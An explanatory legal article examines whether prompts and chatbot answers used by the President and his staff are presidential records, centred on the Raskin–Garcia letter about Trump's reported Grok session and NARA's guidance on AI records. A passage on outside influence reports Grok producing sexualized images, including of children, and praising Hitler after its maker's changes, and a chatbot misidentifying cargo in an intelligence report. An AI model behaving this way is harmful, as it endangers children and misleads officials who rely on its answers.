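# Are White House AI chatbot prompts presidential records? The Raskin–Garcia letter on Trump and Grok

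## The letter and the law it invokes

On October 28, 2026, two Democratic members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump about the AI chatbots that he and his staff use. They claimed that whatever the President and his staff type into a chatbot for official work, along with the chatbot's answers, is "the sole property of the United States and legally must be preserved for posterity" (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). Their claim rests on the Presidential Records Act (PRA) of 1978, which makes the official records of a presidency public property and requires the President to preserve them.

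Raskin was the senior Democrat, or "ranking member", on the House Judiciary Committee, and Garcia held the same post on the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither man chaired his committee because Democrats were then in the minority. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) noted that both stood to become chairmen if Democrats won the House in the midterm elections the following week.

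Raskin and Garcia had already helped lead a brief defending the PRA, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force. Members of Congress (2026) filed the brief on August 26 in a lawsuit that historians had brought to protect White House papers and electronic messages. In April, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions guide the executive branch, had concluded that the Act, on which the two members' letter relies, is unconstitutional.

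Raskin and Garcia's claim covers the President, his staff and his advisers in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices around him. It applies to every prompt (what a user types, says or uploads) that any of them submitted while carrying out the President's "constitutional, statutory, or other official or ceremonial duties", and to every output that came back. They copied that phrase from the Act's definition of a presidential record. They named five chatbots but did not limit the claim to them: Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. On their reading, a speechwriter who has ChatGPT tidy up a presidential statement creates a record, just as the President does when he asks Grok about a war.

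### The December meeting with Musk

Raskin and Garcia open their letter by asking whether the President has been seeking Grok's advice on how to do his job. The question came from *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile based on an interview with Trump and published on October 1, 2026. The profile reported that Musk had returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a "clandestine" meeting, during which Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduced the passage the same day.

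At the time, U.S. forces were firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump alleged were smuggling drugs. He asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. The following month, U.S. forces seized Maduro on Trump's orders, and people did celebrate in the streets.

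Most of this comes from one person. TIME attributes Grok's answer to an anonymous official who was in the room, and Cortellessa's follow-up article of October 30 also attributes the detail about the hours of questions to an official who was present. The claim that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious" is attributed only to "officials", who may or may not have seen the session. The passage that Goddard reproduced doesn't include a transcript or identify the device or account that Trump used. The device and account largely determine who has a copy of the conversation, so a records lawyer would want to know them before almost anything else.

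Raskin and Garcia read slightly more into the story than it supports. They put Grok's answer in quotation marks, as if quoting the chatbot, but the words are TIME's paraphrase of what the official remembered. The letter takes them from an article in TechCrunch, a technology news site, whose headline said Grok "reportedly" encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. A forecast that many Venezuelans would welcome Maduro's fall is a claim about public opinion, not a recommendation to send troops, although a President already inclined to send them might well have heard it as one.

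Kimmins (2026), in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*, traced the lawmakers' concern to reporting that suggested the Grok sessions had inspired the operation. AFP's more careful report, published in The Korea Times as *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The missile strikes had also begun before Trump put his question to Grok, which counts against a strong version of the claim that Grok inspired the operation.

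None of this defeats the legal claim, because it does not depend on Grok having changed anyone's mind. The PRA covers material that the President creates or receives in the course of activities relating to his official duties, which can include advice he ignored. The claim does require that a conversation took place and that it touched on official business. A question about how a country would react to the capture of its president looks official, but hours of talk about a President's legacy may be harder to classify.

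### Why Raskin and Garcia want the conversations kept

The lawmakers called the episode "deeply troubling" and gave three reasons, each with a string of incidents.

Their first concern is the use of error-prone advice in decisions about war. Trump, they wrote, had consulted Grok but not Congress, which holds the constitutional power to declare war, and had let into foreign policy a technology that is "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone". They cited two military incidents, both from news reports of September 18, 2026:

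- CNN reported that the U.S. military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report alleged that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Raskin and Garcia wrote that the interception could easily have set off a war with China.
- Bloomberg reported on a U.S. strike that hit an Iranian elementary school and killed at least 123 children. The letter attributes the strike in part to the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology".

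As AFP's report in The Korea Times notes, neither incident establishes a role for Grok. The ship incident is still a good example for the lawmakers' purpose, because a chatbot's mistake at one analyst's desk nearly led to a military confrontation. The school strike fits less well. "Artificial-intelligence technology" is a much wider category than chatbots, and when Raskin and Garcia return to the strike later in the letter, they refer only conditionally to the "faulty advice of an AI chatbot". Both incidents may be good reasons to save AI conversations in general, but they involve people whom the PRA mostly does not cover. Prompts typed in a military command or an intelligence agency ordinarily come under a separate statute for agencies, the Federal Records Act (FRA).

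Raskin and Garcia also argued that the President and his advisers endanger national security when they use chatbots on unsecured systems. Much of their evidence concerns the administration's handling of secrets and does not involve AI. They wrote that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used unsecured channels to tell his wife, his brother and his personal lawyer about impending U.S. strikes, and that the federal regulator of futures markets lets Americans bet on military invasions. They also wrote that a U.S. soldier used classified information to place large bets on Maduro's ouster through Polymarket, a prediction market. The letter presents this as fact, but its source, an April 2026 Justice Department press release, announced it as a criminal charge.

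The betting case is relevant because a gambler or a foreign intelligence service would have wanted to see a President's question about capturing Maduro, asked weeks before the raid. According to TIME, Trump put the question to a product of Musk's company. Raskin and Garcia added that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. A footnote cites Newsweek's figure of $4.7 billion for the revenue that Tesla, Musk's car company, earned in China between April and June 2026, about 17 percent of its total for the quarter.

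Nobody has shown that the December session was unsecured. The federal government also buys Grok. According to Kimmins, the Pentagon signed a deal in July 2025 to use it. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the government's personnel office also use it to varying degrees. Wilkinson adds that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's bid for FedRAMP High, the strictest grade in the federal program that vets cloud services for security. TIME's account is compatible with either a session on a government account, under a government contract, or a session on Musk's own phone, and the two could leave very different trails.

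The last of the three reasons is influence by outsiders. A chatbot's designers can shape its answers to suit their commercial, political or personal aims, and the President would have no easy way to notice. The lawmakers took their examples from Grok:

- Musk reportedly directed Grok's engineers to embrace sexualized material. Over 11 days users then had the chatbot generate millions of sexualized images, of which an estimated 23,000 depicted children. The letter also mentions a Wyoming man who used Grok to make and spread thousands of explicit images of his young stepdaughter.
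- Musk altered Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" answers. In July 2025 the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler.

Fortune (2025) independently reported the "MechaHitler" episode and said that xAI removed the posts and promised tighter safeguards. Wilkinson recounts that in February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 civic and public interest groups complained to the White House budget office about Grok's "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety". Raskin and Garcia also quote Grok's own explanation of its turn to Nazism, attributing the change to "Elon's recent tweaks". This evidence deserves less weight, because a chatbot has no reliable information about how its makers changed it and can produce a plausible explanation anyway. The order of events is better evidence, since the posts came after Musk announced changes.

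This is the strongest of the three reasons for keeping the conversations. If a company can change how its chatbot behaves from one month to the next, a historian cannot find out what Grok told the President in December 2025 by asking Grok the same question in 2035. The 2025 model may no longer exist, and even the same model can answer a question differently the second time. A saved copy of the exchange would be the only reliable evidence. If a conventional briefing paper is lost, historians can usually still learn what it advised from drafts, the author's files or the author's memory.

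The letter, written during campaign season, also contains political rhetoric that has no bearing on whether a prompt is a presidential record. It refers to a "Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot", and its closing passage, which House Oversight Democrats (2026) reprinted in their October 29 press release, warns of an "unelected oligarch" who may be steering U.S. policy through an "AI-generated alter ego".

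### The briefing they asked for

Besides preservation, Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing from a White House representative by 5 p.m. on November 11, 2026. Going by Wilkinson and by AFP's report in The Korea Times, they wanted to hear about:

- the President's own use of AI chatbots
- the policies for retaining prompts and outputs
- the contracts with the companies that supply the chatbots
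- the systems that detect staff who break the rules
- cybersecurity safeguards, including any restrictions on entering classified information
- who can get at the data, outside companies included
- past incidents with chatbots that had raised concerns.

Wilkinson reports that they set the date to give their committees time for legislation or other remedies. An unnamed White House official told Politico, which first obtained the letter, that the White House preserves all the records the law requires. That answer leaves open whether the White House thinks the law requires it to keep prompts.

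Most of the list sensibly focuses on systems and contracts. A duty to preserve a chatbot conversation means little if the only copy is on a company's servers under terms that let the company delete it, or if an aide can have the conversation on a personal account outside White House systems. The questions about vendors address the first problem, and the questions about detecting violations address the second.

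The press release mentions no demand that the White House hand over the conversations, though the refrain in the letter's closing passage, "Americans have a right to know," could suggest one. The statute the lawmakers cite requires a President to keep his records so that people can read them later, but it gives Americans no right to read them while he is in office.

### The Presidential Records Act in outline

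Until the 1970s, a President's papers belonged to him. *The Presidential Records Act* (Stuessy, 2023), an overview for Congress that the Congressional Research Service updated in May 2026, describes how earlier Presidents took their papers home and left them to family archives, university libraries or other institutions. Franklin Roosevelt changed the custom, but not the law, in 1938, when he announced a new kind of building to house his papers and open them to the public. The next year Congress allowed the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, to accept them as a gift. Congress passed a law on presidential libraries in 1955, and later Presidents made similar gifts.

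The arrangement was weak because it relied on the donor. No one had the legal means to check whether a donated collection was complete, so the public had to trust Lyndon Johnson when he said in 1971 that his library left out nothing critical or unpleasant.

Richard Nixon's resignation in August 1974 led to the end of the custom. Nixon had taped White House conversations that documented how he and others responded to the investigations of the Watergate burglary. Shortly after he resigned, he signed an agreement with Arthur Sampson, the head of the General Services Administration, the government's property agency. It allowed Nixon to destroy the tapes after ten years and provided for their destruction at his death if he died sooner. A House committee objected that the agreement "ignores the public interest in preserving them", as well as the needs of Congress, executive agencies and historians.

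Congress responded that autumn with the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act, which President Gerald Ford signed in December 1974. It ordered Sampson's agency to take "complete possession and control" of the Nixon administration's materials. The act applied only to Nixon, but four years later the PRA set a rule for later Presidents.

The central provision of the Presidential Records Act of 1978 gives the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records, a sentence Raskin and Garcia quote in their first footnote. Broadly, a presidential record is documentary material that the President, his immediate staff, or the parts of the Executive Office of the President that advise or assist him create or receive in the course of official activities. Similar rules apply to the Vice President. Purely private material unrelated to official duties is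 a personal record and stays with the President. Since Congress amended the law in 2014, whether information must be kept has depended on its content, regardless of the medium it is stored in. This matters for chatbots, which nobody had in mind when the law was written.

While in office, a President manages his own records. The Act requires him to take "all such steps as may be necessary" to ensure that his activities, deliberations, decisions and policies are adequately documented, and to set up controls for managing the resulting records. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) advises the White House on request. The Archivist must consult Congress before the White House disposes of records that may be of special interest to Congress. Otherwise, the White House decides what to save and builds the systems that save it, which is why two members of Congress wrote to the President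 to ask how his staff store their prompts.

When the President leaves office, NARA takes custody of the records. The public gets no access for the first five years, while archivists process them. The former President can then have certain categories withheld until the twelfth year, when those restrictions end. Trump's second term ends in January 2029, so under the Act's normal schedule the public could first request a Grok conversation from December 2025 in January 2034. Congress can sometimes see a former President's records sooner through "special access", but Stuessy notes that the Act's wording leaves it unclear whether members of the minority party can use it on their own. The Act gives no automatic access to a sitting President's records, and he can assert executive privilege over them case by case.

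All of this assumes that the Act still binds the White House. OLC advised the President in an April 1, 2026 opinion that he "need not further comply with its dictates". On May 20, a federal district court in Washington ordered the administration to comply with the Act while the case continues.

Federal agencies work under the Federal Records Act (FRA), which has its own definitions and procedures. Only some EOP offices fall under the Presidential Records Act (PRA), so the letter's phrase "advisors in the Executive Office of the President" does not settle which law covers a given adviser. The same chatbot question about Venezuela would ordinarily come under the PRA if the President typed it and under the FRA if a Pentagon analyst did.

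## Deciding whether a prompt or an answer is a presidential record

Congress defined a presidential record in section 2201 of the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, and a chatbot exchange has to satisfy every part of the definition:

- The exchange is documentary material.
- Someone created or received it.
- That person was the President, one of his immediate staff, or a unit or individual in the EOP that advises or assists him.
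- He or she did so in the course of activities that relate to the President's official duties or affect them.
- No exclusion applies. The main exclusion is for personal records.

The prompt and the output need to be considered separately because a person in the White House usually writes the prompt, while a company's software generates the output.

### Documentary material, typed or spoken

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) section lists materials that filled White House files in 1978, such as correspondence, maps, photographs and films. The list is open-ended and finishes with "electronic or mechanical recordations, whether in analog, digital, or any other form". The definition covers a typed prompt and its answer once a phone, laptop or server stores them. It also covers photographs that an aide uploads and images that the chatbot generates.

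Spoken conversations are harder to classify. Raskin and Garcia wrote in their letter that Trump spent hours "talking to" Grok. Cortellessa wrote that Trump spent them "asking Grok questions", which he could have done by voice or by typing. Speech alone leaves no documentary material, whether the President is speaking to a chatbot or to his chief of staff. But an app that takes spoken questions usually converts them to text, and many apps keep the transcript. If Grok's app kept a transcript or the audio, that file is documentary material, just as a tape of an Oval Office meeting would be. The White House had nothing to preserve if the session left no transcript, audio or other material.

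It might still have had to write something down, because section 2203(a) requires the President to document his official work adequately. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered that duty in *American Historical Association et al. v. Donald Trump et al* (2026), the May 20 opinion in the historians' lawsuit. He wrote that the Act gives the President "considerable discretion" over how to create, preserve and maintain records, and repeated an appeals court's warning to judges not to micromanage a President's daily operations.

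That makes it hard to argue that every chatbot conversation needs a note. A memo explaining why Trump decided to seize Maduro and what advice he considered could adequately document the decision without mentioning Grok, especially if intelligence officers had told him the same thing. The case for a note is much stronger if Grok's answer significantly influenced the decision and no other document shows this. Public reporting doesn't establish whether the answer had that influence. Agencies have less discretion, because the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* calls on them to document substantive decisions that officials make orally.

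A note about the session would be a presidential record. Any notes that TIME's anonymous official took in the room would probably be presidential records too, if that official was on the President's staff. The President has more discretion over what to write down than over what to keep. If a transcript exists and meets the definition, section 2203(a) requires him to preserve it, and he can discard it as worthless only after consulting the Archivist.

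### Who created the prompt and who received the answer

The words "created or received" are alternatives. A staff member who types a prompt creates it. The chatbot writes the answer, but material written outside the White House can also qualify. Letters from foreign leaders, for example, become presidential records when the President receives them in the course of his work. A lawyer could also argue that the President creates an answer by asking for it, but the lawmakers don't need that argument if he received it.

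The Act does not define "received", so it is unclear whether reading a chatbot's answer on a screen counts as receiving it. In guidance on the same word in the law for agencies, the National Archives says that text on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is "not necessarily" received unless someone captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. If that reading applied to the White House, an answer that Trump read on Musk's phone and never saved might fall outside the Act.

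The PRA's wording counts against carrying over the capture requirement. Section 2203(b) requires the White House, as far as practicable, to sort materials into presidential and personal records "upon their creation or receipt" and file the two separately. Staff sort and file materials they have already received, so receipt can hardly depend on filing. A capture requirement would also let an aide keep any answer out of public ownership by leaving it in the app.

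The ordinary meaning of "received" is less helpful to the lawmakers, because a person who reads a memo and hands it back has arguably seen it without receiving it. But a chatbot's answer is a reply to a particular user, and the app delivers it to that user's screen. The better reading is that an official receives the answer when it arrives there, though a court could disagree.

Musk's presence complicates things further. In the passage that Goddard reproduced, Trump asks the questions, but nothing indicates whose hands were on the device. There are several possibilities:

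- Trump dictated and Musk typed. Trump created the prompt, in the same way that he creates a letter by dictating it to a secretary.
- Trump wondered aloud and Musk composed a question of his own. Musk then created the prompt, and he no longer worked for the President. Raskin and Garcia call him a "former advisor". If Trump read the exchange on the screen, he still received the answer, and arguably the prompt above it.
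- Musk wrote the question, read the answer aloud and kept the phone. This is the worst case for the lawmakers. Trump heard what Grok had generated, but the only documentary material stayed with a private citizen.

An older case slightly supports treating a President and an outsider as joint creators. In *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. National Archives and Records Administration*, a dispute over audiotapes from Bill Clinton's presidency, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the tapes as "created by" Clinton and the historian Taylor Branch. The court was summarizing what the plaintiff wanted, so the phrase isn't a ruling on authorship.

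Who created the material matters more than who owns the device. The definition of a presidential record is not limited to material on government equipment, and the government's lawyers conceded before Judge Bates that presidential records the President makes on a personal device would typically have historical value.

Companies commonly give their chatbots standing instructions that users never see. These instructions probably fall outside the definition of a presidential record because the President neither creates nor receives them. A complete transcript of his session could therefore leave out the reason Grok answered as it did, so preserving prompts and outputs can only partly address Raskin and Garcia's worry about a designer who quietly shapes the advice.

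### Whose prompts count

The definition names the President, so his own use of Grok meets this part of it. For everyone else, it depends on where they work and what they do. *Records management*, a General Services Administration guide for people entering government, lists offices whose work generates presidential records. They include the White House Office, the Vice President's office, the National Security Council and the Council of Economic Advisers.

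Before 2014, the definition covered units and individuals in the Executive Office of the President whose function was to "advise and assist" the President. In 2014, Congress changed "and" to "or". The definition therefore more easily covers a researcher in that office who uses Claude to check dates for a briefing but never advises the President.

The definition excludes an agency's official records, and the Office of Management and Budget, the EOP office that prepares the President's budget, counts as an agency. If its director asks Gemini about farm subsidies, the exchange ordinarily comes under the FRA. If the director then sends the answer to the President, that copy counts as material the President has received.

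### The link to official duties

The letter covers only prompts that officials submitted "in carrying out" the President's duties, but the House Oversight Democrats dropped that limit in their press release the next day. They wrote that AI prompts "submitted by the President and his staff", and the responses, fall within the definition of presidential records and that the White House must preserve them. The preceding sentence mentions official duties, so a charitable reader would apply the limit here too. Taken alone, the claim is wrong, because if Trump asks ChatGPT for help with his golf swing, the exchange belongs to him.

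However, the statute covers more than the lawmakers claimed in their letter. It includes material from activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" the carrying out of the President's duties. An aide who asks a chatbot to compare hotels near a summit isn't carrying out a constitutional duty in any natural sense, but her booking relates to one.

The quality of an answer does not affect whether it is a presidential record. A wrong, useless or offensive answer to an official question is still material that an official received in the course of official work, and later readers may be most interested in its errors.

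### Personal records and the other exclusions

A personal record must be "of a purely private or nonpublic character" and must neither relate to the President's official duties nor affect them. Secrecy alone doesn't make a record personal. TIME called the December meeting with Musk "clandestine", but a question about a foreign leader is about foreign policy even when it's asked in secret.

The difference between the definitions that matters for chatbots is that a presidential record must come from an activity connected to the President's official duties, while a personal record must itself be unconnected to them. Suppose the President breaks off during a briefing on Venezuela to ask Grok to suggest a birthday present for a grandchild. The briefing is official, but the question and the list of gifts are personal. The definition of a presidential record excludes personal records, so the President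 keeps the exchange about the present.

The statute gives three examples of personal records. The first is diaries and similar notes that nobody prepares, uses or circulates for government business. The other two are materials about private political associations and certain election materials, as long as they have no relation to official duties and no direct effect on them.

A White House lawyer would probably cite the diary example first, since people confide in chatbots. The closest comparison is the Clinton tapes. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group, sued for access to tapes of 79 conversations Clinton had with Branch to create an oral history of his presidency. The National Archives maintained that the tapes were not presidential records. At the hearing, the government's lawyer called them a former president's "personal audio diary", according to a transcript posted by Judicial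 Watch (2022). Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled against the group in 2012.

So a President can record long conversations with an outsider about his presidency, and the government may still treat the recordings as his own. But the case is weaker authority than it may seem, because the government also argued that no private plaintiff could make the Archives seize the tapes, and Judicial Watch could have lost on that ground whatever the tapes were. Tom Fitton, the group's president, later drew a much broader lesson in The Washington Times' *Presidential records found right in Clinton’s drawer*, arguing that if Clinton had the tapes, they were "presumably personal". The statutory definition depends on what the material relates to and how people used it, and doesn't mention who ended up holding it.

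Most chatbot use seems unlike keeping a diary, because people usually ask a chatbot questions to get answers they can use rather than to record their thoughts. If someone uses the answer for government business, the diary example no longer fits.

The remaining exclusions apply to few prompts or answers. One covers stocks of publications and stationery, and another covers extra copies that staff make for convenience and clearly mark as such. If an aide uploads a policy memo and asks for a summary, the White House might call the uploaded memo an extra copy. But the instruction and the summary are new, and a later reader may need to know which version of the memo the chatbot summarized.

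The White House makes the initial decision on whether a prompt or an answer is a presidential record. GSA's guide refers questions about record status to the White House Counsel and warns that each item's status becomes hard to determine once personal and presidential material are mixed. Courts can review the White House's decision to a limited extent. Judge Bates relied on an appeals court precedent that lets judges examine guidelines on what counts as a presidential record, but not supervise how a President manages records that everyone agrees are presidential.

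### The objection from web searches

A White House lawyer could accept every step so far and still object that the argument covers too much. If a question to Grok is a presidential record, then so is a search for the weather in Paris before a state visit, a glance at an online map, or a request to check the spelling of a prime minister's name. Staff make such queries all day. The lawyer would say that Congress can't have wanted the National Archives to store them, so the definition must have an unwritten exception for trivial material.

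The best precedent for the lawyer concerns web browsing. The Cause of Action Institute, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records, to seek the browsing histories of senior officials, including the budget director and the agriculture secretary. In an opinion by Judge Neomi Rao (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a ruling that the histories were not "agency records".

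That reasoning fits the PRA poorly, though. FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and also controls. According to the ABA Journal's *DC Circuit rules against group seeking internet browsing histories of government officials*, nobody disputed that the agencies had created the histories, and the argument was over control. Blutstein (2021), in *Court opinion issued August 20, 2021*, quotes the reasons the agencies won, which were their policies on keeping and accessing the histories and the fact that they "did not use" them. Section 2201 has no control test. Under the PRA, the United States owns and controls any record that meets the definition. An aide who reads an answer and puts it into a speech has also used it, unlike an agency whose computers merely logged the sites its director visited.

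The government has already made a version of the triviality argument about text messages. It told Judge Bates that Congress could not plausibly have meant to cover "informal conversations" or messages without unique information, and that covering them would create a "senseless and indiscriminate retention mandate". Bates rejected this argument, finding no exception in the statute for informal messages that meet the definition of a presidential record. He wrote that neither the White House nor a court could override Congress's choice.

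His ruling was preliminary, and it concerned a section on messaging accounts that doesn't obviously cover a chatbot. He also wrote that gossip and personal conversation would typically be personal records, and that some texts probably contain no meaningful information. He took his examples from White House guidance, which mentions messages such as "call me" and "what room for the meeting". A prompt asking a chatbot to fix a comma might be treated the same way.

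The statute deals with trivial material mainly by allowing its disposal. Under section 2203(c), the President can dispose of records that no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value after consulting the Archivist. That provision would have little purpose if worthless material never became a presidential record. The law for agencies differs by making fitness for preservation part of the definition of a record.

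A web search that a covered official makes for work, and that leaves a saved trace, is probably a presidential record, though most such searches are fit for early disposal. Raskin and Garcia's defenders might prefer to distinguish chatbots from search engines, because a search usually leads to a page that anyone else can find, while a chatbot composes a new answer that may exist nowhere else. That is a good reason to value the chatbot's answer more, but the definition of a presidential record doesn't make this distinction, and search engines now write answers too.

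This will strike some judges as absurd, and courts sometimes read statutes narrowly to avoid absurd results. But the White House would gain little from such a ruling in this dispute, because a threshold just high enough to exclude spelling checks would not exclude a President's question about capturing another country's leader.

### The Oval Office session as a test

Three questions show how the definition applies to the December session. TIME reported two of them, the question about Maduro's capture and one about Trump's legacy. The third is a hypothetical question about how a particular Republican candidate for the House should answer attacks on her voting record.

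If Trump's own words went into Grok, the app saved the exchange and he read the answers on the screen, then all three prompts are documentary material that the President created, and all three outputs are documentary material that he received. None is an agency's record, a stock of publications or a convenience copy. Whether each is a presidential record therefore depends on its link to official duties and on the exclusion for personal records.

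**Maduro.** Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and a President would weigh the likely public reaction to Maduro's capture before sending troops. The prompt and the answer both relate to his duties as commander in chief and his conduct of foreign policy. Trump may have been thinking aloud, but the diary example doesn't cover notes that a President uses for government business, and a personal record can't relate to his duties in any case. Both the prompt and the answer are therefore presidential records. This is the lawmakers' best example, and its main weaknesses are factual. If Musk wrote the question and read out the reply, it is doubtful that Trump received any documentary material. If the exchange was spoken and the app saved nothing, the lawmakers have only the weaker argument that someone should have written a note.

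**Legacy.** TIME did not report the wording, which matters a great deal here. "Which of my policies should I finish before I leave?" is a request for advice on governing, so both the question and the answer are presidential records. "Will historians rank me above Reagan?" is closer to what Clinton discussed with Branch. Under the statute's text, it is still more likely a presidential record, because a verdict on how someone performed as President relates to how he carried out his duties, and a personal record can have no such relation. But the government's treatment of the Clinton tapes gives the White House a respectable argument for calling the exchange personal, and White House lawyers make the first decision.

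The chatbot's answer might also affect whether an exchange is a presidential record. Suppose Trump asks only about his reputation, and Grok replies that a peace agreement would improve it. That answer relates to foreign policy even if the prompt alone does not. A sensible records officer would keep the two together, because the advice makes little sense without the question.

The invented campaign question concerns the election of a particular individual to federal office. Materials of that kind are personal records if they have no relation to the President's official duties and no direct effect on them. The word "direct" matters because every House race has some effect on what a President can get done. Advice on how a candidate should defend her votes helps her win, and any effect on the President's duties is later and indirect. The prompt and the output are therefore both personal records.

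If Trump instead asks whether cutting a tariff in October would help the same candidate, both his prompt and the answer are presidential records, because he is asking about an official act. His political motive doesn't exclude the exchange, since the definition expressly includes political activities that relate to the President's duties.

The session reportedly lasted for hours, so a single transcript might contain all of these questions. The definition covers "any reasonably segregable portion" of a document, so the White House can leave the campaign exchange with Trump and send the Maduro exchange to the National Archives. Separating a chatbot conversation is harder than separating a stack of letters, because chatbots generally use the earlier part of a conversation to compose each new answer. If Trump had spent an hour telling Grok that he wanted to be remembered for bold action abroad,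 that might have affected Grok's answer about a raid on Venezuela, and a historian who received only the Maduro passage could not tell. The word "reasonably" supports keeping such passages together.

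## Why agency staff's prompts are judged by a different test

If a Pentagon analyst had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture and then done nothing with the answer, the exchange would probably not be a government record. Agency staff work under the FRA, and on August 21, 2026, the National Archives told agencies how that law applies to AI. William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, signed the notice (AC 11.2026). In the attached memo, the Archives states that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records".

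Two months later, Raskin and Garcia told the President what sounds like the opposite, but both statements could be right because they concern different laws. The memo still matters to the White House dispute because several offices in the EOP work under the FRA, and because a White House lawyer who wanted a narrow reading of the PRA would probably start with the memo. It also affects many people. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, an official counted more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May.

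### How the National Archives reads the definition

Under the FRA, a federal record is recorded information, in any format, that an agency made or received under federal law or in the course of public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or for the value of the data in it. The National Archives explains each of the four key terms.

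An agency has "made" information when its employees or contractors create or record it as part of their official duties. Under that definition, an agency has made a work prompt once an employee types it, wherever the chatbot company stores it.

"Received" means that agency staff, or someone acting for them, accepted or collected the information in the course of their duties. NARA doubts whether an agency has "received" a chatbot's answer before someone captures it and uses it for official purposes.

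Information is "preserved" when the agency files it or keeps it in some other systematic way. NARA gives the example of an agency that has its FOIA staff save the prompts they used to search files with AI, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration.

"Appropriate for preservation" covers material that the agency should keep even if its policies don't mention it. Without this term, an agency could avoid having records by saving nothing. NARA ties the term to the agency's legal and business needs, so a historian's interest in a prompt might not be enough to make it a record.

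NARA then lists six circumstances that can make AI material a record:

- the agency used it in official business
- officials relied on it in making a decision
- someone shared it with others
- it became part of the agency's systems
- the agency controlled it
- the agency has some other business or legal reason to keep it.

NARA doesn't rank these factors or say how many are enough. Each agency decides "based on its business needs and practices" and can ask NARA for advice on a particular case.

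The factors can also conflict. Suppose an agency buys ChatGPT under a contract that lets its administrators search and export every conversation. The answers are on a company's platform, which counts against record status, but the agency arguably controls them. Two years before the memo, Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, raised a related problem in comments that EPIC (2024) posted. She pointed to a clause in an agreement between OpenAI and the Department of Homeland Security that mentioned the company's own storage processes, and she questioned whether an agency could search such material in response to a FOIA request.

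### What NARA expects agencies to keep

The memo lists AI materials that are likely to be federal records and, separately, materials that likely are not. The table pairs items from the two lists by type, and its right-hand entry for prompts comes from one of NARA's scenarios.

| Material | Likely a federal record | Likely not a federal record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either shared or used for more than personal convenience | Early research questions that the employee never saves, shares or uses |
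| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that the agency never acts on |
| Meeting notes | AI summaries that staff circulate or that serve as the official record | Notes for the user's own recollection |
| Audit trails (logs of AI use) | Captured and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept only to refresh the employee's memory |
| Software | Models, algorithms and code written by or for the agency | Commercial products that the agency has not significantly modified |
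| Training data | Copies of agency records | Data that the agency must return to a vendor |

Documents about buying and running AI platforms are also likely records.

NARA's software entry excluded the programs themselves, but an employee's conversation with one of them can still be a record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reflects some confusion about the entry, reporting that "uses of" programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are likely not records.

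The memo's entry for prompts is stricter than its introduction. In the introduction, NARA joins reliance, official use, sharing and incorporation into an agency system with "or", which suggests that any of them might be enough. On the list of likely records, a prompt must be in an agency system and must also have been useful to someone for official purposes or have gone to other employees. In a September 23 Mastodon post, Marcum (2026) wrote that prompts are records "only if they're maintained on agency systems". Many agencies will probably read the memo that way, but Marcum's summary goes slightly too far, because the list gives likely examples and an unsaved prompt that the agency needed could still be "appropriate for preservation". Marcum also complained that the public did not appear to have had a chance to comment on the policy.

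In one of NARA's two scenarios, an employee preparing a white paper asks an AI platform exploratory questions, with the audit trail switched on in case she wants to return to them. She then changes the paper's focus and never saves the exchange in an agency system, shares it or uses it in her research. NARA concludes that the questions and answers are likely non-records. The audit trail doesn't change this, because NARA treats it like rough notes that an employee keeps for her own convenience.

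In the other scenario, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, so it captures that person's log for its investigation. The agency's filing rules require it to store such logs in the case file. The log is now a federal record, although the employee's prompts have not changed.

These cases are easy because nearly all the facts in each support the same conclusion. Much ordinary chatbot use is harder to classify. An employee might read an answer, change her recommendation because of it and close the browser tab. She relied on the answer in official business, which favors treating it as a record, but she saved nothing, so it doesn't match the list. NARA lets the agency decide that case.

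### How soon an agency can delete its AI records

An agency may destroy federal records only under a schedule that NARA has approved. But two existing categories could cover a large share of chatbot conversations, and both allow quick deletion.

A transitory record is one an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need to meet financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it once the need has passed, without waiting 180 days, so an employee who needs a chatbot's answer only for an afternoon can delete it that evening.

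An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. If ChatGPT drafts a report, the finished report follows the usual schedule for reports. The National Archives says, "The fact that AI was used is secondary."

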